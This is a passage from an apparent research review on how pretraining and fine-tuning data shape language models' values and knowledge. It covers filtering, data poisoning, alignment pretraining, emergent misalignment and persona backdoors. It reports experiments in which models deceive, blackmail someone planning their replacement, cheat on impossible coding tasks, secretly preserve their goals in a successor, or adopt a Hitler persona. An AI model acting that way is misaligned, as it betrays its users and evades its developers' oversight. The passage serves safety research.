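After post-training, the models trained on 4chan were less toxic than the unexposed ones and better at recognising toxicity. The fine-tuning data were general instructions and preferences, with no special focus on abuse. If the exposure had given the models a lasting preference for abuse, we would expect them to have stayed more toxic. These results fit the persona selection model and are the best experimental support so far for calling this kind of exposure instrumental.

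The base model is the exception, since its output does reflect its training text. Anyone who uses a model with little or no post-training gets the 49.5, not the 27.5. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, reports, for example, that models trained on the competition's corpus produced hate speech in conversations with a "teacher" model. A later analysis found racist and sexualised text in the corpus, which was supposed to resemble what children hear, and the organisers released a detoxified version.

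A larger gap in the evidence is that extremism is a matter of belief, and Li and colleagues scored only language. The posts were full of politics, so the models presumably learned many extremist claims along with the insults. A model could stop using slurs and still lean towards those claims, and Perspective API would give a politely worded case for ethnic separation a low toxicity score. None of the tests measured the models' political stance, whether the effects spread to other topics, or which tasks the models would choose.

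The 10% share of toxic text is also unrealistically high. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about one document in 2,000 in Dolma was extremist or hateful, so 10% is roughly 200 times as much. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer to measuring a value, because it concerns preferences. For three pairs of entities, the study added public-discussion text promoting one entity over the other to pretraining data, then tested which one the models preferred. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a base model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the gap from 18.6 points to 7.4, leaving about 40% of the effect. In models with 709 million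 and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after fine-tuning, even though the base models had acquired the preference about as strongly.

So a preference learned in pretraining can partly survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Perhaps ordinary instruction data reduce toxicity because they contain little abuse, but do nothing to counter a preference for one name over another. If that is right, an extremist opinion that post-training never addresses might persist better than swearing. The trend with size is encouraging, but 1.3 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

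### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also rewrite harmful text, which might preserve the knowledge without teaching the model to write that way. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. For pages that scored 1 to 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the text to explain what was sensitive or harmful about it. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then converted those conversations into educational articles, which they call moral education.

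One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching is a painful part of American history, connected to racism. The rewrite's opening leaves out the city, the year and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. It also adds that the victims were hanging from trees, which the original doesn't say. The original was a plain archive caption with no hostility to remove. Rewriting with a small model can evidently lose or invent facts.

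Maini and colleagues also put a warning token at random points in harmful passages so that the model would learn to associate the token with harm. When the finished model writes, a method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave all of them standard safety training, after which nearly every harmful request failed. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but tends to make models refuse less often. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with after this fine-tuning.

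| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | 8.4% |

The model trained on only the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the first model never having seen harmful text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of pretraining text about AI systems, describes its results as consistent with this explanation. The drop from 43.8% to 33.6% suggests that a model can get the benefit of seeing harmful text from a version that explains it. The later rows are less relevant to exposure, because refusals and moral education directly teach the behaviour the test measures.

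The warning tokens had to be added during pretraining. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the attack rate was around 30% after the mathematics training.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied when these steps should begin. They used the same data and model size, and trained on 600 billion tokens. Some models got the rewritten and tagged text from the start. Others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a final group trained only on safe pages throughout.

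The best time to start the interventions depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the interventions began partway through training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, all three kinds of model were safest when the interventions began at the start of training, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the warning token meant. Right after instruction tuning, attack rates were in single digits whatever the timing, so timing mattered mostly for base models and after further fine-tuning.

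Models that started training on the rewritten text earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer. Their results with ordinary sampling suggest that a model can spend a good part of pretraining on safe text alone and still learn to handle harmful material later. A model seems to do worse if it is never trained on any harmful material, even in rewritten form.

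### A challenge to filtering and rewriting

More recent evidence is less favourable to rewriting. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects so that they could control everything a model read. They counted text as harmful only if it went from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it. Text describing a drug's effects, including dangerous ones, was acceptable, since a patient might reasonably ask about them. They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked them either by writing the first word of the answer for the model (prefilling) or by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

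| Treatment of the pretraining text | Success of prefilling | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful text rewritten as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given here |
| All mention of dangerous effects removed | near 0 | near 0 | 53.9% |
| Harmful text removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

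Models that had never read a harmful sentence could still answer harmful questions by working backwards from what they knew about side effects. Only removing all information about dangerous effects stopped this, but that also removed much of the models' useful knowledge. The verdicts in the last row are the labels "safe" and "unsafe", placed after each passage so that the model learns to check what it has just written.

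This finding is about knowledge. A model has not come to favour poisoning people just because an attacker can trick it into naming a poison. The same caution applies to any attack rate, though the rates after fine-tuning on mathematics come closer to measuring the model's default behaviour, since nobody was trying to make it misbehave.

Li, Tang and colleagues also retested SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues had released. It still refused almost all direct harmful requests, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples it complied with more than 75%, or more than 60% when it used SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues had tested only harmless fine-tuning, so the new result shows a limit of their method more than it contradicts their findings. The verdict method has a similar limit. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks on it succeeded 7% of the time when the developer controlled the process and mixed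 in a few safety examples, but 79.5% of the time when the attacker had full control.

### What filters remove about women and minorities

Filters also disadvantage the people that hateful text is often about. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now disclose less about their filters than a few years ago. They then ran seven filters on samples of English web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 pages and 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in a database built from Wikidata and Wikipedia. They classed these people as Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries.

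C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 3.0% of mentions of post-colonial women, compared with 2.3% and 1.6% for men in the same groups. Dolma's hate-speech classifier removed far less overall, but it was still two to three times as likely to remove a mention of a woman (0.9% for Western women and 0.7% for post-colonial women) as a mention of a man (0.3% for both groups).

Some of the removed text is pornography. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. Their method counts only named people with an entry in the database, so it misses sentences about "refugees" or "Muslims", which matter more for extremism. They cite a 2021 study by Jesse Dodge and colleagues that covers some of this gap by linking C4's filtering to a loss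 of terms for vulnerable groups.

Filtering pages for quality does not avoid the problem. A filter that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences that mentioned people but kept about 90% of the toxic ones. Longpre and colleagues had also found that quality filters made models more likely to produce toxic text.

The text removed from C4 also complicates the 4chan experiment, which used C4 as its clean text. The models trained without 4chan posts may have had unusually little training text about the minorities in ToxiGen's statements, and the 4chan posts mention those groups often. Part of the improvement in detection could therefore come from having more text about these groups, hostile or not, in which case news reports and replies to hate speech might have helped as much. Li, Chen and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus that kind of text, so their results cannot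 show whether the hostility was necessary.

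## What filtering the training data removes

The toxicity experiments suggest that filtering out abuse is not worthwhile, since models trained on less of it recognised it less well and often behaved no better after safety training. But developers also filter to keep models from learning facts that could help someone build a weapon, and filtering is much better at that. People who say that a filter "works" may mean that the model knows less or that it behaves better, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

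### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter used a list of about 6,000 technical terms that a language model had extracted from research papers. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

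They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge that could be relevant to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing scores 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and compared the probability it gave each answer. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed.

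The knowledge was also hard to restore in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. They also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning quickly undid it, even when the text came from ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden knowledge that filtering had largely kept the models from learning.

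Filtered models could still use the removed information when it was supplied in a prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by one of the organisations involved, reports that the filtered model scored near chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. By analogy, a model trained without any white nationalist manifestos could probably still summarise one that a user pasted in, though it might miss the coded references.

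*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found a smaller effect. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered accuracy on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction the paper reports. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

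They also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the best of their classifiers at sorting labelled examples. But when they added it as a second check on the pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Language models had written the labelled examples, which may not have resembled real web pages. Extremist text would probably be even harder to filter, because classifiers often confuse reporting on hatred with promoting it.

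### Filtering words instead of documents

Harmful information often sits in a few words of an otherwise useful document. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short quotations in its English training documents. A model could presumably learn extremist slogans from news reports in the same way. A filter that works on whole documents would have to discard the reports to remove the slogans.

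Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. In one version, the medical tokens marked by their classifier stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers also replaced these tokens with a placeholder.

With the placeholder method, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answered a health question by calling bone cysts "a type of bacteria". They also did slightly worse in biology,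 but not noticeably worse in subjects further from medicine.

A model can learn when to refuse medical questions even if medical content was filtered from its training data, but how well it learns depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

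Their explanation also suggests why toxicity is different. A model trained without medical tokens can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so a model can't recognize it by its unfamiliarity. Extremist text is probably similar, apart from a few coded terms. The filtered models were also poor at telling branches of medicine apart, which suggests that a model trained without extremist text might struggle to tell extremist movements apart, as moderators often need to.

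Filtering can be combined with more active methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as their test case. While pretraining a model on filtered text, they regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone.

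These experiments all measure capability, through exam questions, the quality of answers or how well a model predicts text, and none measures what a model favours. A low virology score is reassuring whatever the model's values are, because it shows that the model could give little help with a weapon from memory. A model's lack of knowledge is less of a safeguard against extremism, because people can spread hatred without technical instruction and a model can express it with little specialised knowledge.

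### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now remove some dangerous material too. The Chinese company Moonshot removed text related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of whether models can exploit real software flaws, a version trained with that text solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

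The cuts therefore removed only a small part of the improvement since K3. One reason may be that they came after pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the difference in post-training. If so, the cuts left in place whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. Another reason may be that finding and exploiting a flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter. It also notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes their results hard to compare.

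### Why behaviour is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile their results with the toxicity experiments. They tested models released with *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents. A model can be toxic or willing to help with harmful requests without precise knowledge, so removing documents does less to prevent these tendencies. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it targets a broad field of knowledge rather than a narrower behaviour.

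Extremism involves both facts and tendencies. A movement's history, symbols and recruitment methods are facts, and some of them appear in relatively few documents. Contempt for a minority is closer to a tendency, and a model can learn it from ordinary arguments and stereotypes all over the web.

Results from later training also suggest that a tendency can remain after the obvious examples are removed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers prompted a language model to generate records of an AI agent behaving badly, then removed the harmful actions. Models fine-tuned on what remained still became misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. Something in the wording or the order of the steps may have carried the tendency, but the experiments did not establish which.

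A better filter might look for examples likely to change behaviour, whatever their subject. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter of this kind on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed content moderation. After fine-tuning on the filtered set, GPT-4.1's misalignment score in an automated audit rose by 0.09, compared with 0.13 with no filtering, 0.12 with a conventional classifier, and 0.21 when the researchers dropped half of the data at random. If random deletion can make that much difference, the 0.04 gap between this filter and no filtering could easily be noise.

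### Removing and adding stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the most direct test of whether filtering pretraining text changes a model's dispositions. The researchers filtered text about AI systems to find out whether a model that learns from the web that AIs deceive people and seize power will act that way when it plays an AI.

One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text from which a filter had removed discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of fictional minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter affected 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. In these documents an AI faced a high-stakes decision,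 and it behaved badly in one model's set and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned action, which respects the developers' intentions, and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own goals in the new system. Most of the scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

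| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over almost fully to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others. Filtering helped on both sets of questions, but much less than adding good examples. Doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone.

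The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by picking at random, or by always choosing the first option, since the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The 45% may therefore mean only that a small model had no firm tendency in either direction. The 9% and 6% are much better evidence of a disposition, because a model can't score that far below 50% without consistently recognising and choosing the aligned action.

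The reason filtering helped is less clear. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable and unfavourable, so the improvement does not show that frightening stories caused the harm. The filtered model may have learned too little about AI to identify any advantage in avoiding shutdown. The good documents, however, often showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, which taught the model about both the temptation and the preferred response, much as rewritten harmful text did in *Safety Pretraining*.

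### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on example conversations and preference comparisons. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

The model trained on stories of misbehaving AI was the worst of the four as a base model. Surprisingly, after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did, with or without the prompt, though it was still worse than the model trained on good examples. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, which was also the proposed explanation for the 4chan experiment.

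Timing seems to matter, however. When the researchers added misaligned documents only late in base training, the model made more misaligned choices, and the increase lasted through post-training. Adding good examples in just the last 1% of base training also worked, giving a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the researchers added them throughout. Harmful text in a small, late dataset may therefore deserve more concern from developers than the same text scattered through pretraining.

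Post-training made the model trained on good examples choose misaligned options slightly more often. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety data, which mostly covered toxicity and dangerous requests, and the test, which covered deception and power-seeking. This supports the earlier worry that post-training doesn't change whatever it doesn't address.

The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, while filtering lowered them by about one point. The examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data. The researchers trained only one model per condition because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

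The results meet some of the criteria for evidence of value adoption. The change appeared by default, extended to questions without matching documents and persisted through further training. But every question described a hypothetical situation and offered two prewritten answers. Nobody argued with the models or gave them real tasks in which they could misbehave.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

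In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that tested some of that with the same synthetic documents. OpenAI started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models, that had been through ordinary pretraining. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effects.

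Of the three models, the one trained on good examples did best on the original two-option questions and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern did not hold in conversation. OpenAI used seven sets of tests, including whether a model would deceive users, remove safety checks or blackmail someone who planned to replace it. On five, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on good examples did better on the blackmail tests, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

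In the most realistic tests, the models had tasks to carry out, including impossible programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results across these tests did not differ significantly.

### Explaining the different results

Anthropic attributes more influence to AI stories than OpenAI's results seem to support. According to the press report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, it attributed its models' earlier misbehaviour in fictional tests mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Alignment Pretraining*, though, adding such stories throughout pretraining did little lasting harm. Several differences between the experiments might explain why the good examples had a large effect in only one of them.

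Model size could explain the difference, since OpenAI's model was far more capable, but larger models are evidently not immune to this kind of training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports strong effects in models with up to 110 billion parameters and no effect in the smallest model, which had 4 billion.

The amount of text is also a weak explanation. OpenAI used about two-thirds as many synthetic tokens as the late-training versions of the original experiment, where the effect was large. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few for its model, which had presumably seen far more other text. But Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the content of the later fine-tuning mattered more.

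In one experiment, researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained their largest model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter also meant picking the cheapest crew. When the charter and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

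In conversation, the two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable. Both knew the charter, and they were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. The model still knew what the documents had taught it about the charter and still expressed support for it, but 2% of the fine-tuning examples largely determined how it acted. A questionnaire would have missed this change. The setting was artificial and most versions had only one training run, but the effect is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

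The type of post-training probably also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* used example conversations and preference comparisons, whereas OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues tested a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first. When they replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, the charter documents' effect on the model's choices shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. The difference in post-training is the best available explanation for why the effect faded at OpenAI, but OpenAI did not test it by comparing methods.

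Question format explains some of the rest. Later training did not fully erase the effect, which still appeared on the two-option questions after OpenAI's reasoning training. The synthetic documents described an AI choosing between a good and a bad action, which is almost exactly the choice in those questions. The textbook questions were new but had the same form. A model could have learned which option an AI is supposed to pick in a safety dilemma without this affecting how it writes code.

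OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour, however they end, may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training. This would explain why both sets of documents improved some of the conversation scores. It also fits the surprising result in *Alignment Pretraining* that bad examples led to a better model after post-training. But salience can't be the full explanation, because good and bad examples had very different effects on the base models. OpenAI also raises a less welcome possibility, that the documents made its models better at detecting when they were being tested.

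Other documents may work better than these fictional scenarios. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that documents about a model's constitution (a written statement of its intended character) can improve its behaviour on realistic tasks, and that the improvement can survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result is therefore stronger evidence against the fictional scenarios than against the whole approach.

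The documents in these experiments describe AI systems, the role the Assistant plays, so they could affect its behaviour unusually directly. Extremist text is nearly always written from a human point of view. If the persona selection model is right, such text should shift the Assistant less, although stories about human characters can shift it too. Filtering out extremist text might therefore change a model's defaults by less than the 14 to 18 points that filtering out discussion of AI did, while still removing knowledge that a moderator would need. Adding accounts of people who consider an extremist argument and reject it might change the defaults more, since many of the documents about well-behaved AI took that form, and those documents had a much larger effect than the filter.

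## How fine-tuning on a small dataset shifts values

Extremist writing in a pretraining corpus comes from many different people, and the model learns to predict all of them. Fine-tuning data usually consists of conversations in which the model learns to write the Assistant's side. The user's messages serve as context, and researchers often exclude them from the training error. A slanted reply in such a dataset therefore trains the model to give that reply as the Assistant. This helps explain why a few hundred replies can change a model's defaults when far more text expressing other people's opinions in pretraining may not.

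### Replies as evidence about the speaker

Under the persona selection model, each reply is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose that every reply in a dataset is twice as likely to come from a hard-right speaker as from the usual Assistant (an invented figure). Each reply then doubles the odds that the Assistant is hard-right:

odds after n replies = 2ⁿ × odds before

If the odds start at one to a million, 20 replies bring them to about even, and 40 make the hard-right Assistant a million times more likely than the usual one. Twenty manifestos by 20 authors do not add up this way, because each is evidence about its own author. Real training resembles this calculation only roughly, and the replies in one dataset are not independent. But the calculation shows why a small, consistent dataset can matter a great deal.

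In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained base models on conversations in which one party supplies computer code with security flaws, and varied little more than that party's label. When the label was "assistant", 58.2% of the models' answers in later tests were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when it was "User_2". Changing the label reduced misalignment almost as much as making the code secure, which lowered the figures to 2.6% for "assistant" and 1.6% for "User_2".

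We still need to explain why the change spreads to other topics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the Assistant, asked for a species of bird, answered with a 19th-century name that is now obsolete. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on other topics too, although using old names only for birds would have fitted the training data just as well. For example, it said there were 38 US states and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

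The researchers think the model was more likely from the start to adopt a 19th-century persona in general than only for bird names, because the pretraining data contained many 19th-century writers and presumably nobody who writes like one only when asked to name a bird. They also cite an experiment with bad medical advice, in which confining the bad behaviour to medical questions took larger changes to the weights to reach the same training performance. They admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and that they could not have predicted from a dataset how a model would generalise.

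### Emergent misalignment and its controls

The best-known version of the experiment used an insecure-code dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python. Each reply contains a security flaw that the user did not ask for and the Assistant does not mention. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among these answers.

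Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and training on it had no such effect. The other used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. A decent assistant would write bad code for a teacher who wanted examples, so the replies no longer suggested malice. Since the code had not changed, this is good evidence that the models were learning from what a reply implied about the speaker.

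Dubiński and colleagues later qualified this result by putting the standard questions to GPT-4.1 in wording that resembled the training data. The prompts mentioned a teacher preparing class materials and included a note that the purpose was legitimate. The model trained on the requested flawed code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the one trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o, trained and tested in the same way, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. So a legitimate request removed most of the effect, and the rest appeared only when prompts resembled the training data.

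Training data other than code can produce the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on sets of 6,000 pieces of bad advice, each from a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set produced broad misalignment, while matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

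A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that the fine-tuning did more than wear away safety training. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is a number, so the model had no misaligned writing to copy. It must have drawn on something it already had, and the later section on measurements inside models describes what that may be.

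In *Alignment Pretraining*, pretraining gave little protection against fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. After the fine-tuning, all four models gave about equally extreme answers, including the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

The shift is also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code, and about 120 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, but the model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code.

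### How far the misalignment spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to describing these models as having become evil. They collected 822 ordinary chat prompts that a malicious speaker could answer harmfully. For each one, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or bad advice and had a judge model score the new answers.

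Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. When the researchers rewrote the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

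This rules out a character that behaves the same way everywhere. It fits better with the looser claim that fine-tuning changes the distribution over possible Assistants and the prompt then affects which one appears. A single rate of harmful answers can therefore mislead as a measure of value adoption, because it depends on how closely the test questions resemble the training data. The judge's scores were only moderately reliable, with a 0.60 correlation to human ratings.

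### Ninety facts about Hitler

Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful but not ideological. Betley, Cocola and colleagues used a dataset closer to extremism, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 answers about personal matters that matched Hitler's biography. Each answer, such as one naming Wagner as the speaker's favourite music, was harmless and could have been true of many other people. The model took on the persona of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

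The researchers also trained a version on the biographical answers in distinctive formatting, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. This model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally in most conversations. Even when a question used the formatting, the model gave its name as Hitler only 31% of the time in tests by Dubiński and colleagues, and only 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

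None of the 90 fine-tuning answers expressed a Nazi opinion, so the model must have drawn the ideology from what it had learned in pretraining. It already knew who Hitler was and what he believed, as any model that can help a historian must. Fine-tuning connected that knowledge to the Assistant. Knowledge that was instrumental after pretraining can evidently form the basis of a harmful persona later, without further exposure to extremist text. A content filter on the fine-tuning data would have found nothing objectionable. Keeping Hitler out of the pretraining data might have prevented this result, but the model would then know little about Nazism.

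### Slanted answers about economics and music

The Hitler answers pointed to one notorious man. Graham and colleagues asked whether data with a milder, more common slant could shift a model's politics too. They wrote 200 questions about economics and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best tax base supports taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one supports taxing capital and wealth. Either could appear in a textbook, and the datasets passed content moderation.

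A second pair of datasets had 100 questions about music. The right-leaning speaker prefers country to hip-hop and wants children to hear real instruments and clean lyrics. The left-leaning one calls hip-hop the most inventive genre of the past fifty years. Other datasets, such as 62 questions on business and finance and 50 on workplace policy, imitated commercial work.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1 after training on several of these datasets. The neutral questions are the eight described earlier, each answered 20 times. The other two columns show average extremity, from 0 to 1, on the two larger sets of prompts, which often push the model towards hard-right or hard-left views.

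| Training answers | Examples | Extreme answers to neutral questions | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | 0% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
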